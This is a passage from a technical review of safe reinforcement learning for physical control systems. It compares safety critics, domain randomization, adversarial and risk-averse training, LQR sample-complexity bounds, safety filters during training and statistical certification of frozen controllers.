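Here c is 1 if the step ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and x′ and u′ are the next state and input. Discounting makes distant failures count less. The critic needs only a "failed" or "not failed" label for each step, and no model of the machine.

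Brunke and colleagues describe three ways to use a safety critic. SQRL trains the critic in simulation, then blocks inputs whose estimated risk is too high while the policy learns a related task. Recovery RL trains a second policy only to get away from danger, and gives it control when the critic's risk estimate is too high. Conservative Safety Critics are designed to overestimate the probability of failure, which leaves some room for error.

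The promise depends on how accurate the critic is. In the running example with the weak motor, limited to |u| ≤ 0.1, suppose we train the critic in a simulator with a = 1.1 and no wind. There, the motor can hold the state anywhere up to 1, so the critic correctly learns that x = 0.495 is safe. But on a real machine with a = 1.15 and a steady wind of 0.05, no allowed input can keep the state within the limit if it starts at 0.495. Even with the recovery policy pushing back at full force, the state would pass the limit 11 steps later.

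In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) address this by treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and regard the prediction as unreliable where the networks disagree. A filter policy then trains inside this learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and familiar, a large penalty for leaving that region, and a small penalty for restricting the inputs more than necessary. The task policy learns on the real system while the filter restricts its inputs. The data it collects make more of the system familiar, so the next version of the filter can be less strict.

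Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, and on a walking robot with 17 state variables, six inputs and ground contact. Over ten training runs per task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than PPO-Lagrangian. On the cart-pole it failed at most once per run. Its reward was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on the cart-pole and about the same on the walker.

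This is the best evidence here that a learned filter can protect training on a system with contact. The method needs an initial data set, and the failure counts exclude any failures while collecting it. On the walker, the familiar region also stopped growing usefully, and a method without any safety mechanism earned more reward. The filter's safety depends on the learned model being accurate wherever its networks agree, but they can agree on a wrong prediction.

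### Training on many simulated machines

Domain randomization changes the simulator instead of the objective. Before each run, the algorithm draws parameters such as masses and friction coefficients at random, so the policy must work on many slightly different machines. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it without modification. Brunke and colleagues cite an early success in which a quadrotor learned to fly from camera images entirely in randomized simulated scenes, and then avoided collisions better in the real world.

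Varied training optimises the average over the chosen range. Suppose training in the running example draws the value of a uniformly between 1.05 and 1.15, with the same gusts and a budget of one violating step per run on average. The best fixed target is then about 0.926. Machines with a below about 1.125 never break the limit. A machine with a = 1.15 is within the training range but breaks the limit on about 12 of every 100 steps. The budget allows this because it applies to the average across machines, most of which never break the limit. A machine with a = 1.2, outside the range, breaks it on about 91 of every 100 steps.

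The earlier robust design aims at 0.90 and stays within the limit for every a in the range. The randomised policy earns about 3% more when a = 1.1. So an engineer who already has a reliable range for a gains little here from optimising average performance instead. Randomisation is more useful when the simulator has dozens of uncertain parameters and no one can compute a worst-case design.

### Training against an adversary

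Adversarial training keeps the worst case but leaves the search for it to a second network. The two play a zero-sum game:

max over π, min over ν of E[Σ γ^k·r(x(k), u(k), v(k))]

The policy π chooses the input u, and the adversary ν chooses a disturbance v. According to Brunke and colleagues, the algorithm trains each in turn while holding the other fixed, so the policy faces a steadily stronger opponent. This is close to H-infinity design, and for linear systems an early version from 2005 learned the same controller that H-infinity theory gives.

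As with Lee and Lee's quadrotor, the policy is robust only to the attacks the neural adversary has found. If the adversary in the running example learns to push with the full 0.05, the policy learns to aim at 0.95 and withstands every permitted gust. If the adversary never learns to push harder than 0.02, the policy aims at 0.98, and a gust of 0.05 takes the state to 1.03. Later methods train the policy against a population of adversaries to make missed attacks less likely.

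Training against even a perfect adversary covers only what the designer lets the adversary change. If the adversary controls the wind but not a, which stays at 1.1 in training, the policy aiming at 0.95 can still reach 1.05 on a machine with a = 1.15. Robust control is also limited to its uncertainty set, but it provides a proof for everything inside that set.

### Pessimistic value estimates

A third approach to varied systems builds the caution into the critic. The ordinary update for a cost critic, the Bellman update, sets the cost of an input to the immediate cost plus the expected later cost. A robust update takes the worst model p in an uncertainty set 𝒫:

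Q_c(x, u) = c(x, u) + γ·max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Q_c(x′, u′)]

If the critic were exact, a policy that met the budget under this estimate would meet it on average for every model in the set. But finding the worst model at each update takes a lot of computation.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) replaces the maximum with a weighted average that gives worse outcomes more weight. Its method, RAMU, generates five altered versions of the next state in each recorded transition and sorts them by estimated cost. The worst version gets 46% of the weight, and the others get 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five estimated costs are 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the ordinary average is 2 and the risk-averse one is 3.8. For rewards, the lowest estimates get the most weight.

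They prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst reweighting of the distribution of models. The guarantee concerns average cost and assumes exact critics. It does not cover models that the distribution never produces, since reweighting cannot add them.

The choice of alterations therefore matters. RAMU stretches or shrinks the observed change in each state variable by up to 20%. If the state in the running example rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the altered next states lie between 0.94 and 0.96. But if the state is steady at 0.95, there is no change to stretch or shrink, and all five versions are identical. They would not include the constant push of almost 0.05 that a machine with a = 1.15 adds at that point.

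Queeney and Benosman trained policies on five simulated balancing and walking tasks, then altered the simulators and tested the policies again. A policy counted as safe if it violated its limits on at most 100 of 1,000 steps on average, which is a lenient standard. All methods used the same underlying constrained algorithm. Rewards and costs are measured relative to that algorithm without any protection against model error.

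| Training method | Safe policies | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training only | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-averse weights | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, parameter varied in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

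Domain randomization raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 76% when it varied the parameter that later changed, but achieved almost nothing when it varied a different one. RAMU reached 80% without information about which parameter would change. Adversarial training did about as well, but its adversary controlled 5% of the inputs during training to cause violations, which would be dangerous on a real machine.

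### Fuz-RL against RAMU

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, start from the observation that several errors together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. They represent this with a fuzzy measure m, which assigns a weight to each group of disturbance levels:

m(A ∪ B) = m(A) + m(B) + s·m(A)·m(B)

When s is positive, the combined weight of two groups is greater than the sum of their separate weights. A Choquet integral, a kind of average for such weights, combines the value estimates. Wan and colleagues prove that, for suitable weights, training with this integral is equivalent to solving the worst-case problem.

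In practice, the method adds noise to each state at ten strengths, with five samples at each, and a small network sets the weights of the ten levels. The implementation seems to depart from the theory in two ways. A softmax on the network's output makes the ten weights sum to 1, so the equation for s has the solution s = 0 and the Choquet integral becomes an ordinary weighted average. The network is also trained to match observed returns, not to find the worst case. The experiments therefore support averaging over noisy states with learned weights, but the worst-case equivalence does not obviously apply to the trained policies.

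Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three constrained algorithms and tested each algorithm with and without it on four cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. They disturbed the measurements, the inputs or the machine's parameters, which gave 36 comparisons, each over ten training runs. The share of violations was lower with Fuz-RL in 29 comparisons, unchanged in five and higher in two.

The comparison with RAMU is less one-sided. Fuz-RL earned a higher return in 30 of the 36 cases. The paper also reports a lower risk for Fuz-RL in 19 cases (52.8%), but three of these are ties in the published figures, which leaves Fuz-RL safer in 16 cases and RAMU in 17. On the cart-pole tracking task, RAMU was at least as safe in all nine cases. The tests therefore do not show that Fuz-RL is safer than RAMU.

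Controllers described as robust in this literature can still violate their safety limits often. When a quadrotor following a path received a sustained push, the violation rate was 81% for PPO-Lagrangian, 53% for RAMU and 33% for the best version of Fuz-RL. That is a large improvement, but 33% is still too high for real flight. Wan and colleagues also say that Fuz-RL scales poorly to systems with many state variables, which is where learned safety should have its greatest advantage.

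### The objection from control theory

Control theorists object that none of these methods guarantees safety at any particular moment. Training itself causes violations, and a trained policy that meets its budget may still break a limit at the next step. The budget applies to an average over many runs, which gives little assurance when a machine works next to people.

The usual reply is that a guarantee derived from a false model is no better. If the true a in the running example is 1.2, the robust policy that aims at 0.90 breaks the limit on half of all steps, despite its proof of safety. For a walking robot, where no one has a trustworthy error bound, an engineer may learn more from a measured failure rate than from a theorem whose assumptions do not hold.

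The reply is correct about false models, but that does not make the two approaches equally reliable. With a = 1.2, the randomised policy has 91 violations per 100 steps, against 50 for the robust policy. For every a up to 1.15, the robust policy has none. Its proof also rests on an explicit error bound, so an engineer can test that bound on the real machine and stop relying on the proof if the bound fails. A measured failure rate depends on the assumption that the machine will meet the same conditions in use as in the tests, which is often harder to check.

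## How much data each approach needs: the linear case

Robust control guards against the worst system in a range, while domain randomization optimises the average over it. It is hard to say in general which makes better use of limited data, but researchers can analyse the question mathematically for a linear system with a quadratic cost:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

The designer does not know the matrices A and B, whose entries form a list of d parameters called θ. The disturbance w is Gaussian. The policy is u = Kx, and its cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. If the designer knew θ, the linear-quadratic regulator would give the best gain, K(θ). The excess cost of any other gain is its cost on the real system minus the cost of K(θ).

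*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three designs that start from the same data. The designer runs N experiments with random inputs, estimates θ by least squares and puts a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂.

- **Certainty equivalence** treats the estimate as exact and uses K(θ̂).
- **Robust control** finds the gain whose largest excess cost over all systems in the ellipsoid is as small as possible.
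- **Domain randomization** minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.

### From 1/√N to 1/N

Earlier results seemed to show that robust control needs more data than certainty equivalence. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimated the system matrices, bounded the estimation error and computed a robust controller by system level synthesis. They proved that its excess cost falls at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) then proved that the excess cost of certainty equivalence grows only with the square of the estimation error. Since the error falls as 1/√N, the excess cost falls as 1/N. With 100 times as much data, the excess cost of certainty equivalence becomes 100 times smaller, while the earlier bound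 for robust control becomes only 10 times smaller.

The square appears because the cost is almost flat near the best gain. Suppose the designer of the running example knows neither a nor the motor strength b, whose true values are 1.1 and 1. With Q = R = 1 and no limits on the state or input, the best gain is −0.703. If the estimates are off by e_a and e_b, certainty equivalence has an excess cost of about

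3.29·(0.88·e_a − 0.36·e_b)²

in units of the variance of w. Errors of 0.01 in opposite directions raise the cost by only 0.03%. The bound that Dean and colleagues prove for their robust controller grows in proportion to the error, and allows an increase of 14% here.

Fujinami and colleagues also prove a 1/N bound for their version of robust control, so worst-case design does not inherently lead to the slower rate. The remaining differences are the constant multiplying 1/N and the amount of data needed before each bound applies.

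### Comparing the constants

The constants depend on two matrices. The Fisher information FI measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter, and its inverse is roughly the variance of the estimates after one experiment. The Fisher information is large when the system amplifies its inputs. As Dean and colleagues point out, unstable systems are therefore easy to estimate but hard to control, and the reverse is true of heavily damped ones. The matrix H measures how much excess cost results from an estimation error in each direction.

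| Design | Leading term of the bound | Data requirement grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹·τ¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d·‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

The trace, tr, adds up the effects of errors in all directions. The norm ‖H·FI⁻¹‖ measures the largest effect, and multiplying it by d treats every direction as if it were the worst one.

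In the running example with a and b unknown, suppose N experiments give independent errors in the two estimates, each with variance v/N. Errors in a then contribute about 2.5v to the trace and errors in b about 0.4v, for a total of about 3v. The norm is also about 3v, because only one combination of the two errors affects the gain. For example, overestimating a by 0.05 and b by 0.12 changes the gain only from −0.703 to −0.702. The robust bound multiplies the norm by d = 2, which gives 6v. This is equivalent to treating the whole estimation error as if it pointed in the harmful direction, although on average only half of the squared error does.

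The gap can be much wider in larger systems. With n states and m inputs, A and B have n(n + m) entries, but the gain has only nm. The constant in the robust bound is therefore at least (1 + n/m) times the trace. For a quadrotor with 12 states and 4 inputs, it is at least 4 times the trace.

These comparisons ignore constant factors. The trace term has the same form in the bounds for certainty equivalence and domain randomization, but it is multiplied by 4 in the first and by at least 40 in the second. For systems that are stable without control, Fujinami and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the trace term by more than a constant factor if it must work for every system close to the true one.

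Domain randomization achieves the 1/N rate only because its sampling range shrinks as data accumulate. The bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampled parameters. If an engineer keeps the range fixed, that term stays the same however much data arrive.

### Is the gap fundamental?

All three entries for the leading term are upper bounds, so a larger constant does not prove that robust control performs worse. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the gap is fundamental, because a robust design always optimizes for the worst error in the ellipsoid, but they have no lower bound to prove it.

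The running example gives some reason to doubt the conjecture for the design they analyse. Suppose the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 0.1 around the estimates a = 1.1 and b = 1. Certainty equivalence uses a gain of −0.703, and minimising the largest excess cost gives about −0.716. If the circle shrinks to a tenth of its size, the difference between the two gains falls from about 0.012 to about 0.0001, much faster than the estimation error. With enough data, the two designs therefore have almost the same excess cost, and the factor of 2 appears only in the bound.

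Robust control usually minimises the largest cost. Fujinami and colleagues instead minimise the largest excess cost, a version they call nonstandard and chose because it simplifies the analysis. The usual version would give a gain of about −0.80 for the larger circle and −0.713 for the smaller one. The gap between its gain and the certainty-equivalent gain shrinks only as fast as the estimation error, so the extra cost remains a fixed multiple of the unavoidable one. The conjecture is more plausible for the usual version.

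### When data are scarce

The case for robust control is strongest when the estimate is poor. Fujinami and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state system in which a = 1.05, b is known to be 1, and the cost weights are 1 for the state and 1,000 for the input. Because the input weight is so large, the best policy uses as little control as possible. If the estimate of a is 1.01, certainty equivalence gives a gain of −0.042. The real state then grows by about 0.8% per step, and the long-run cost is infinite.

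Suppose the confidence interval for a runs from 0.95 to 1.07. A robust design must stabilise every system in this interval, since the largest excess cost would otherwise be infinite. The optimal gain for a = 1.07, which is −0.14, stabilises them all and multiplies the real system's state by 0.91 at each step. So a suitable gain exists, and the robust design cannot produce a gain that fails to stabilise the real system.

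The last column of the table shows how much data each proof requires, apart from terms common to all three. P is the matrix that gives the optimal remaining cost from each state, and ‖P‖ is large when a system is hard to control. τ is the size of B or 1, whichever is larger. The exponent of τ is 16 in the table and the proof. Fujinami and colleagues wrote 12 in one sentence of their preprint but corrected it in the published version.

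The radius r describes how easy the system is to stabilise robustly. Every set of systems within r of the real one must contain a member whose optimal gain stabilises all the others, with a common bound on how much the state varies. In the one-state example, a general formula guarantees this only for r up to 2 × 10⁻¹³, but a direct calculation gives r = 0.75. Since ‖P‖ is about 112, the data requirement for robust control contains a factor of about 1.6 × 10⁸, compared with 3 × 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence.

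Neither number is a realistic estimate of how many experiments are needed. Certainty equivalence stabilises this system whenever the estimate lies between about 1.016 and 2.4. Fujinami and colleagues say the requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so the table does not prove that certainty equivalence needs more data. The evidence for that comes from examples and simulations. Dean and colleagues, for instance, found in simulation that controllers based on the estimate alone were frequently unstable even with abundant data, while their robust method found a stabilising controller after few observations.

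Domain randomization should have a similar advantage. In the one-state example, the average cost over the interval is infinite unless the gain is stronger than −0.07, and any gain that strong stabilises the real system. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the data requirement of domain randomization lies between those of the other two methods. But the requirement they prove is higher than that for certainty equivalence, because they could not rule out that a gain with a low average cost has a very high cost near the real system.

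### The numerical experiments

Fujinami and colleagues tested all three designs on a slightly unstable system with three states, three inputs and 18 unknown parameters. They repeated the procedure with 500 random seeds for each amount of data and compared the median excess costs. Robust control and domain randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence.

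This supports the conjecture about domain randomization, but it is weaker evidence that robust control is inherently less efficient. The experiment's robust controller was designed for only 30 systems drawn at random from the ellipsoid. Thirty points cover the 18-dimensional ellipsoid unevenly, which can pull the controller away from the estimate and increase its cost.

They also compared certainty equivalence with domain randomization on a simulated pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. Both controllers planned ahead. Certainty equivalence used the estimated parameters, while domain randomization minimised the average cost over 15 sampled pendulums. Domain randomization again did better with little data, and the two converged at similar rates. They did not include a robust controller in this test. They set the sampling radius by hand to 2/N, where N is the number of recorded trajectories.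 This radius shrinks faster than the usual 1/√N estimation error, so with a lot of data the samples may no longer surround the true parameters.

### Why averages are easier to compute

For each candidate gain, the designer of a robust controller must also find the worst system, which is a second optimisation problem. Dean and colleagues note that solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable when the errors are in the entries of A and B. Designers therefore minimise an upper bound on the worst cost, usually through matrix inequalities, and accept some extra conservatism. The resulting programs also require a lot of computation when there are many states.

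Minimizing the average cost does not require a search for the worst-case system. The designer can draw some systems at random, compute the gradient of the cost on each and average the results. This estimate equals the true gradient on average, whereas the highest cost in a random sample usually underestimates the true worst case and never exceeds it. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, point out that graphics processors can simulate the sampled systems in parallel. They found that drawing new systems at each step gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed sample. The same kind of gradient step also works for a neural policy.

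Gradient descent is still difficult when the current gain leaves some sampled systems unstable, because their cost is infinite. In their experiments, Fujinami and colleagues start from the certainty-equivalent gain and leave out any sampled system that the current gain does not stabilise, but they do not prove that this converges. A later method keeps all the samples, starts with a discount factor small enough to make every cost finite, and gradually raises it. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to give the first proof that gradient descent reaches the best gain for a fixed sample of systems.

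The proof requires the systems to be extremely similar. For the running example with Q = R = 1, it allows the coefficients to differ by less than one ten-millionth, but a alone varies by 0.10. The proof by Nguyen-Le and Matni has a similar restriction. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) instead limits each update so that the new gain still stabilises every sampled system. This method needs an initial gain that stabilises them all, and without further assumptions it may stop at a suboptimal gain.

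Sometimes a single gain is not enough. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) lets the policy use several past states and gradually lengthens this memory during training. It gives examples in which memory helps one policy stabilise several systems.

### Cost and stability without state limits

None of these results covers the safety limits of the running example. At x = 1, the best gain of −0.703 requires a larger input than the motor can supply, and no policy can guarantee |x| ≤ 1 under Gaussian disturbances. A quadratic cost penalises large states but does not forbid them, so a policy with almost no excess cost could still break a limit. For a system with hard limits and bounded disturbances, an engineer could use the same confidence ellipsoid to size the margin of a predictive controller or barrier filter.

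The bounds also assume that the real system is linear. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not cover errors in the form of the model, although robustness to such errors is a major reason for using domain randomization in robotics. If the machine has friction that no choice of A and B can describe, more data still shrink the ellipsoid around the best linear approximation. Robust control and domain randomization then both approach certainty equivalence, so they protect less against the error from friction, even though that error remains.

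## Training with a filter and testing the finished controller

An engineer can attach a safety filter to a finished policy or keep the filter active while the policy learns. Attaching it afterwards requires no change to the training. But the filter replaces some of the control inputs the policy chooses, so the policy no longer runs on the system it learned to control. If the policy keeps pushing towards a limit while the filter pushes back, the inputs may jump back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

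Training with the filter removes this mismatch and protects the machine during exploration. It can also make learning harder, because the policy may learn from the result of a different input than the one it proposed.

### Where to place the filter during training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to set up this training. The first makes the filter part of the environment. The learning algorithm stays the same and treats the filter as an unknown part of the machine, and the critic estimates the value of the proposed input. The second makes the filter part of the policy, as the last layer of the network, like the correction of Donti and colleagues. The critic estimates the value of the executed input, and training differentiates through the filter's quadratic program.

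Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for either placement of the filter. For some algorithms, such as the actor-critic method A2C, the individual training updates are also identical, because the policy is random and the critic estimates the value of states rather than inputs. For other algorithms, the placement matters because of action aliasing, in which the filter maps many proposed inputs to one executed input.

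Suppose the state in the running example is 0.9 and the filter allows only u ≤ −0.09. It replaces every proposal from −0.09 to 0.5, which is 59% of the motor's range, with −0.09. These proposals all lead to the same next state and reward. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic therefore gives them all the same value. The policy normally improves by following the critic's slope, which is zero here. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic can have a useful slope at −0.09, but the gradient through the filter is zero, as it was for Donti and colleagues' correction with a single input.

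With several inputs, aliasing removes only the part of the gradient that lies along the filter's correction. It removes more of the gradient at a corner, where several limits apply at once.

A trained critic is never exact, and its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to keep improving. The gradient through an active filter has no such errors to help the policy, so aliasing should do more harm when the filter is part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. They used a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs each. Placing the filter in the environment gave clearly better returns on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the filter in the policy did not converge.

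### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes the proposal u to a different input ũ:

r(x, ũ) − w·‖u − ũ‖²

With w = 1 in the example above, a proposal of 0.10 receives a penalty of 0.19² ≈ 0.036, and a proposal of −0.05 receives a penalty of 0.0016. The penalty shrinks as the proposal approaches −0.09, so the policy now has a direction in which to improve.

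A reward penalty cannot fix the zero gradient when the filter is part of the policy. Designers can instead add the squared correction to the policy's training loss, but this moves proposals only as far as the edge of the safe inputs. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the future penalties of each proposal, so the policy can also learn to avoid states where it would need correcting later. The second critic worked better on three of the tasks, but the simpler loss worked better for navigation, where the best safe input usually lies on the edge.

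Placing the filter in the policy matched or beat placing it in the environment with a penalty. But this comparison favors the policy version by using the better of its two remedies on each task, and the policy version needed 3 to 12 times as much computation. For both reasons, placing the filter in the environment is the sensible default.

Aliasing, where the filter maps many inputs to the same one, can still stop learning when the filter is part of the environment. Kushwaha and Biron found this when they trained SAC on a cart-pole with their barrier filter. Four of ten runs never learned, with returns between 8 and 32 compared with about 136 for the others. In one run that failed, the filter mapped 55% of the input range to a single input, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned.

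Adding a correction penalty with w = 0.3, scaled to the input range, brought all four runs to returns between 134 and 137 without violations. With w = 1, one run recovered only partly. Training the critic on executed inputs, while the policy still followed the critic's slope at the proposed inputs, gave similar results on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, one of five runs stalled despite the penalty. This method also made training about six times slower, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem for every training target.

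### Filtering after training or during it

In theory, training with a filter need not reduce the return. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that the best policy under a sufficiently permissive filter is as good as the best safe policy. No amount of training can recover the reward lost to an overly cautious filter. The earlier barrier filter is an example, because it holds the state at 0.80 instead of 0.90.

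In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the practical benefit of training with a filter. Their simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight slightly larger than its position limits. They trained PPO with a predictive filter, penalised the filter's corrections, and started every episode from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. The table compares this method with ordinary PPO and with PPO that received a fixed penalty for each violation. The highest possible return is 250.

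| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| Violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

Attaching the filter to the ordinary policy reduced its return from 222 to 200. Training with the filter gave a return of up to 214, but a well-chosen violation penalty already achieved 210, and returns varied by about 14 around each average. The clearest benefit was that violations almost disappeared during training. The few that remained came from slack variables in the filter. Each training step took about five times as long, but the policy needed far fewer steps.

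The returns without the filter show that, with small correction weights, the policy relied on the filter to fly at all. A weight of 10 prevented this, but every policy still broke the limits once the filter was off.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then took policies trained in simulation and flew each one five times on a real quadrotor. With the filter active, the return was 264 for ordinary PPO, 312 for PPO with a violation penalty of 1, and 316 for the best policy trained with the filter, so a simple penalty again gave most of the improvement. The hardware filter also lacked a worst-case guarantee, because they treated the largest model errors as outliers and sized the margin for an error of 0.052, although the largest they measured was 0.127.

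Training with the filter makes a larger difference when the task constantly pushes against the limits. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) deliberately chose reference paths that leave the safe set. A simulated quadrotor with ten states was not allowed to go above 3 m while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m, and a unicycle had to follow a curve that leaves its lane.

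The PS2-RL method uses a backup barrier function like the one described earlier, but with a learned backup policy. Training rewards this policy for quickly and safely reaching a small region that a linear controller provably keeps the machine inside. Nobody has to verify the backup policy in advance, because the filter relies only on simulated runs that reach the region. The task policy then trains with the filter as its last layer.

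The table shows the results of ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The error is the typical distance from the reference, measured sideways for the unicycle. Model predictive shielding is the switching method described earlier.

| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
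| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Most of the policies trained only with penalties or constraints often broke the limits. Training with a high penalty led to no violations on the unicycle and none larger than 4 mm on the quadrotor, but the tracking error was roughly double that of PS2-RL.

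Yun and colleagues also separated the effect of the filter from that of training with it. When they attached the filter to the quadrotor's policy only after training, every episode was still safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no episode was safe. The filter's quality also mattered. With a hand-designed backup policy instead of the learned one, the quadrotor's error was 1.34 m. The experiments assume that the designer knows the dynamics exactly, so they don't test the effect of modelling error.

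### Removing the filter after training

Filters are difficult to run on some machines, such as walking robots, which have little computing time to spare and noisy state estimates that can mislead the filter. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a barrier filter only in simulation. It also adds a reward term that penalises the policy for proposing unsafe actions or needing large corrections, so that the policy learns to avoid both by itself.

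They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the success rate in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no safety measures. Adding the reward term during training fixed most of this problem. But training with the reward term alone worked almost as well, so the filter contributed little to what the final policy had learned. The filter contributed more when random disturbances affected the robot's speed, where the success rate was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the reward term alone.

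A humanoid robot trained with the combination avoided obstacles and climbed 0.3 m steps without a filter, while a policy trained without the safety terms stumbled on the same steps. These runs are demonstrations and don't establish a failure rate. In the simulated task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so an engineer who can run the filter should keep it.

### Limits that the filter does not cover

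Kushwaha and Biron kept the filter active and compared SAC trained with it to SAC trained with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. On six cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, with five training runs each, the filtered policies never broke a limit that the filter covered. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier broke these limits in 3.6% and 9.6% of episodes on the two cart-pole tasks. The penalty method was sensitive to the penalty weight. With a tenth of the chosen weight, 26% and 56% of episodes on the cart-pole tasks were unsafe, while ten times the chosen weight cut quadrotor returns by 44% to 61%.

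The filter enforces only the limits for which the designer has written a barrier function. In the 3D quadrotor's tracking task, the only such limit was the minimum altitude. The filtered policy broke speed, angle or rotation limits on 12.6% of steps, about as often as ordinary SAC. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for all the limits reduced this to 0.0% and lowered the return from 213 to 204. This combination is a practical compromise, but it controls violations of the additional limits only on average, which is weaker protection than the filter gives.

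### Testing the frozen controller

Neither form of training proves that the finished controller is safe when the filter's margin may be wrong. Kushwaha and Biron therefore test the policy and filter together. They freeze both, choose an acceptable risk α and an error probability δ, and run n new episodes. An episode counts as unsafe if it breaks a covered limit at any step. If k episodes are unsafe, the controller passes when

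P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ

The left side is the probability that a controller with a true risk of exactly α would have k or fewer unsafe episodes in n. If k = 0, it is (1 − α)^n. For example, 0.99^300 is 0.049, so 300 episodes without a violation show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of episodes are unsafe.

Kushwaha and Biron set α to 5%, which allows up to 8 unsafe episodes in 300. A controller passes reliably only if its true risk is well below the limit. With a true risk of 1%, it passes more than 99% of the time, but with a true risk of 3%, it passes only about 45% of the time.

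This test needs no model, and the steps within an episode can depend on each other to any degree. The episodes must be independent of each other and come from the conditions of interest, and the controller must stay the same throughout the test. Eisele and colleagues, for instance, retrain their filter and policy from scratch in every round, so each round would need its own test.

The same procedure can choose the filter's margin. Kushwaha and Biron multiply the calibrated margin by 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, in that order, and run 300 new episodes for each value. They stop at the first failure and keep the last margin that passed. Each margin needs new episodes because changing the margin changes which states the policy visits.

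The fixed order keeps the probability of approving a bad margin to at most 5%, because no bad margin can be approved unless the earliest bad one passes, and that has at most a 5% chance of happening. If all six margins were slightly too risky, an engineer who tested every one and accepted any that passed could have up to a 26% chance of approving a bad controller.

The order can also cause safe controllers to fail. On the cart-pole, the largest margin left the filter without a valid input, so every policy failed immediately. All 20 passed when Kushwaha and Biron started a new sequence at the original margin, but the second attempt raises the overall error probability to as much as 10%.

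### Certification results

Kushwaha and Biron certified 68 of the 80 policies they had trained with the filter. They ran each certified policy for 200 more episodes, and the worst was unsafe in 4.0% of them, below the 5% limit. Most of the 12 policies that failed certification were PPO policies on the quadrotors whose true risk was above the limit or too close to it to certify.

They also tested 120 policies trained without a filter, using ordinary SAC, a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. Of these, 78 passed as trained, and 114 passed with a filter added after training and the margin chosen by the procedure above.

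| Machine | Certified as trained | Certified with added filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 13 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
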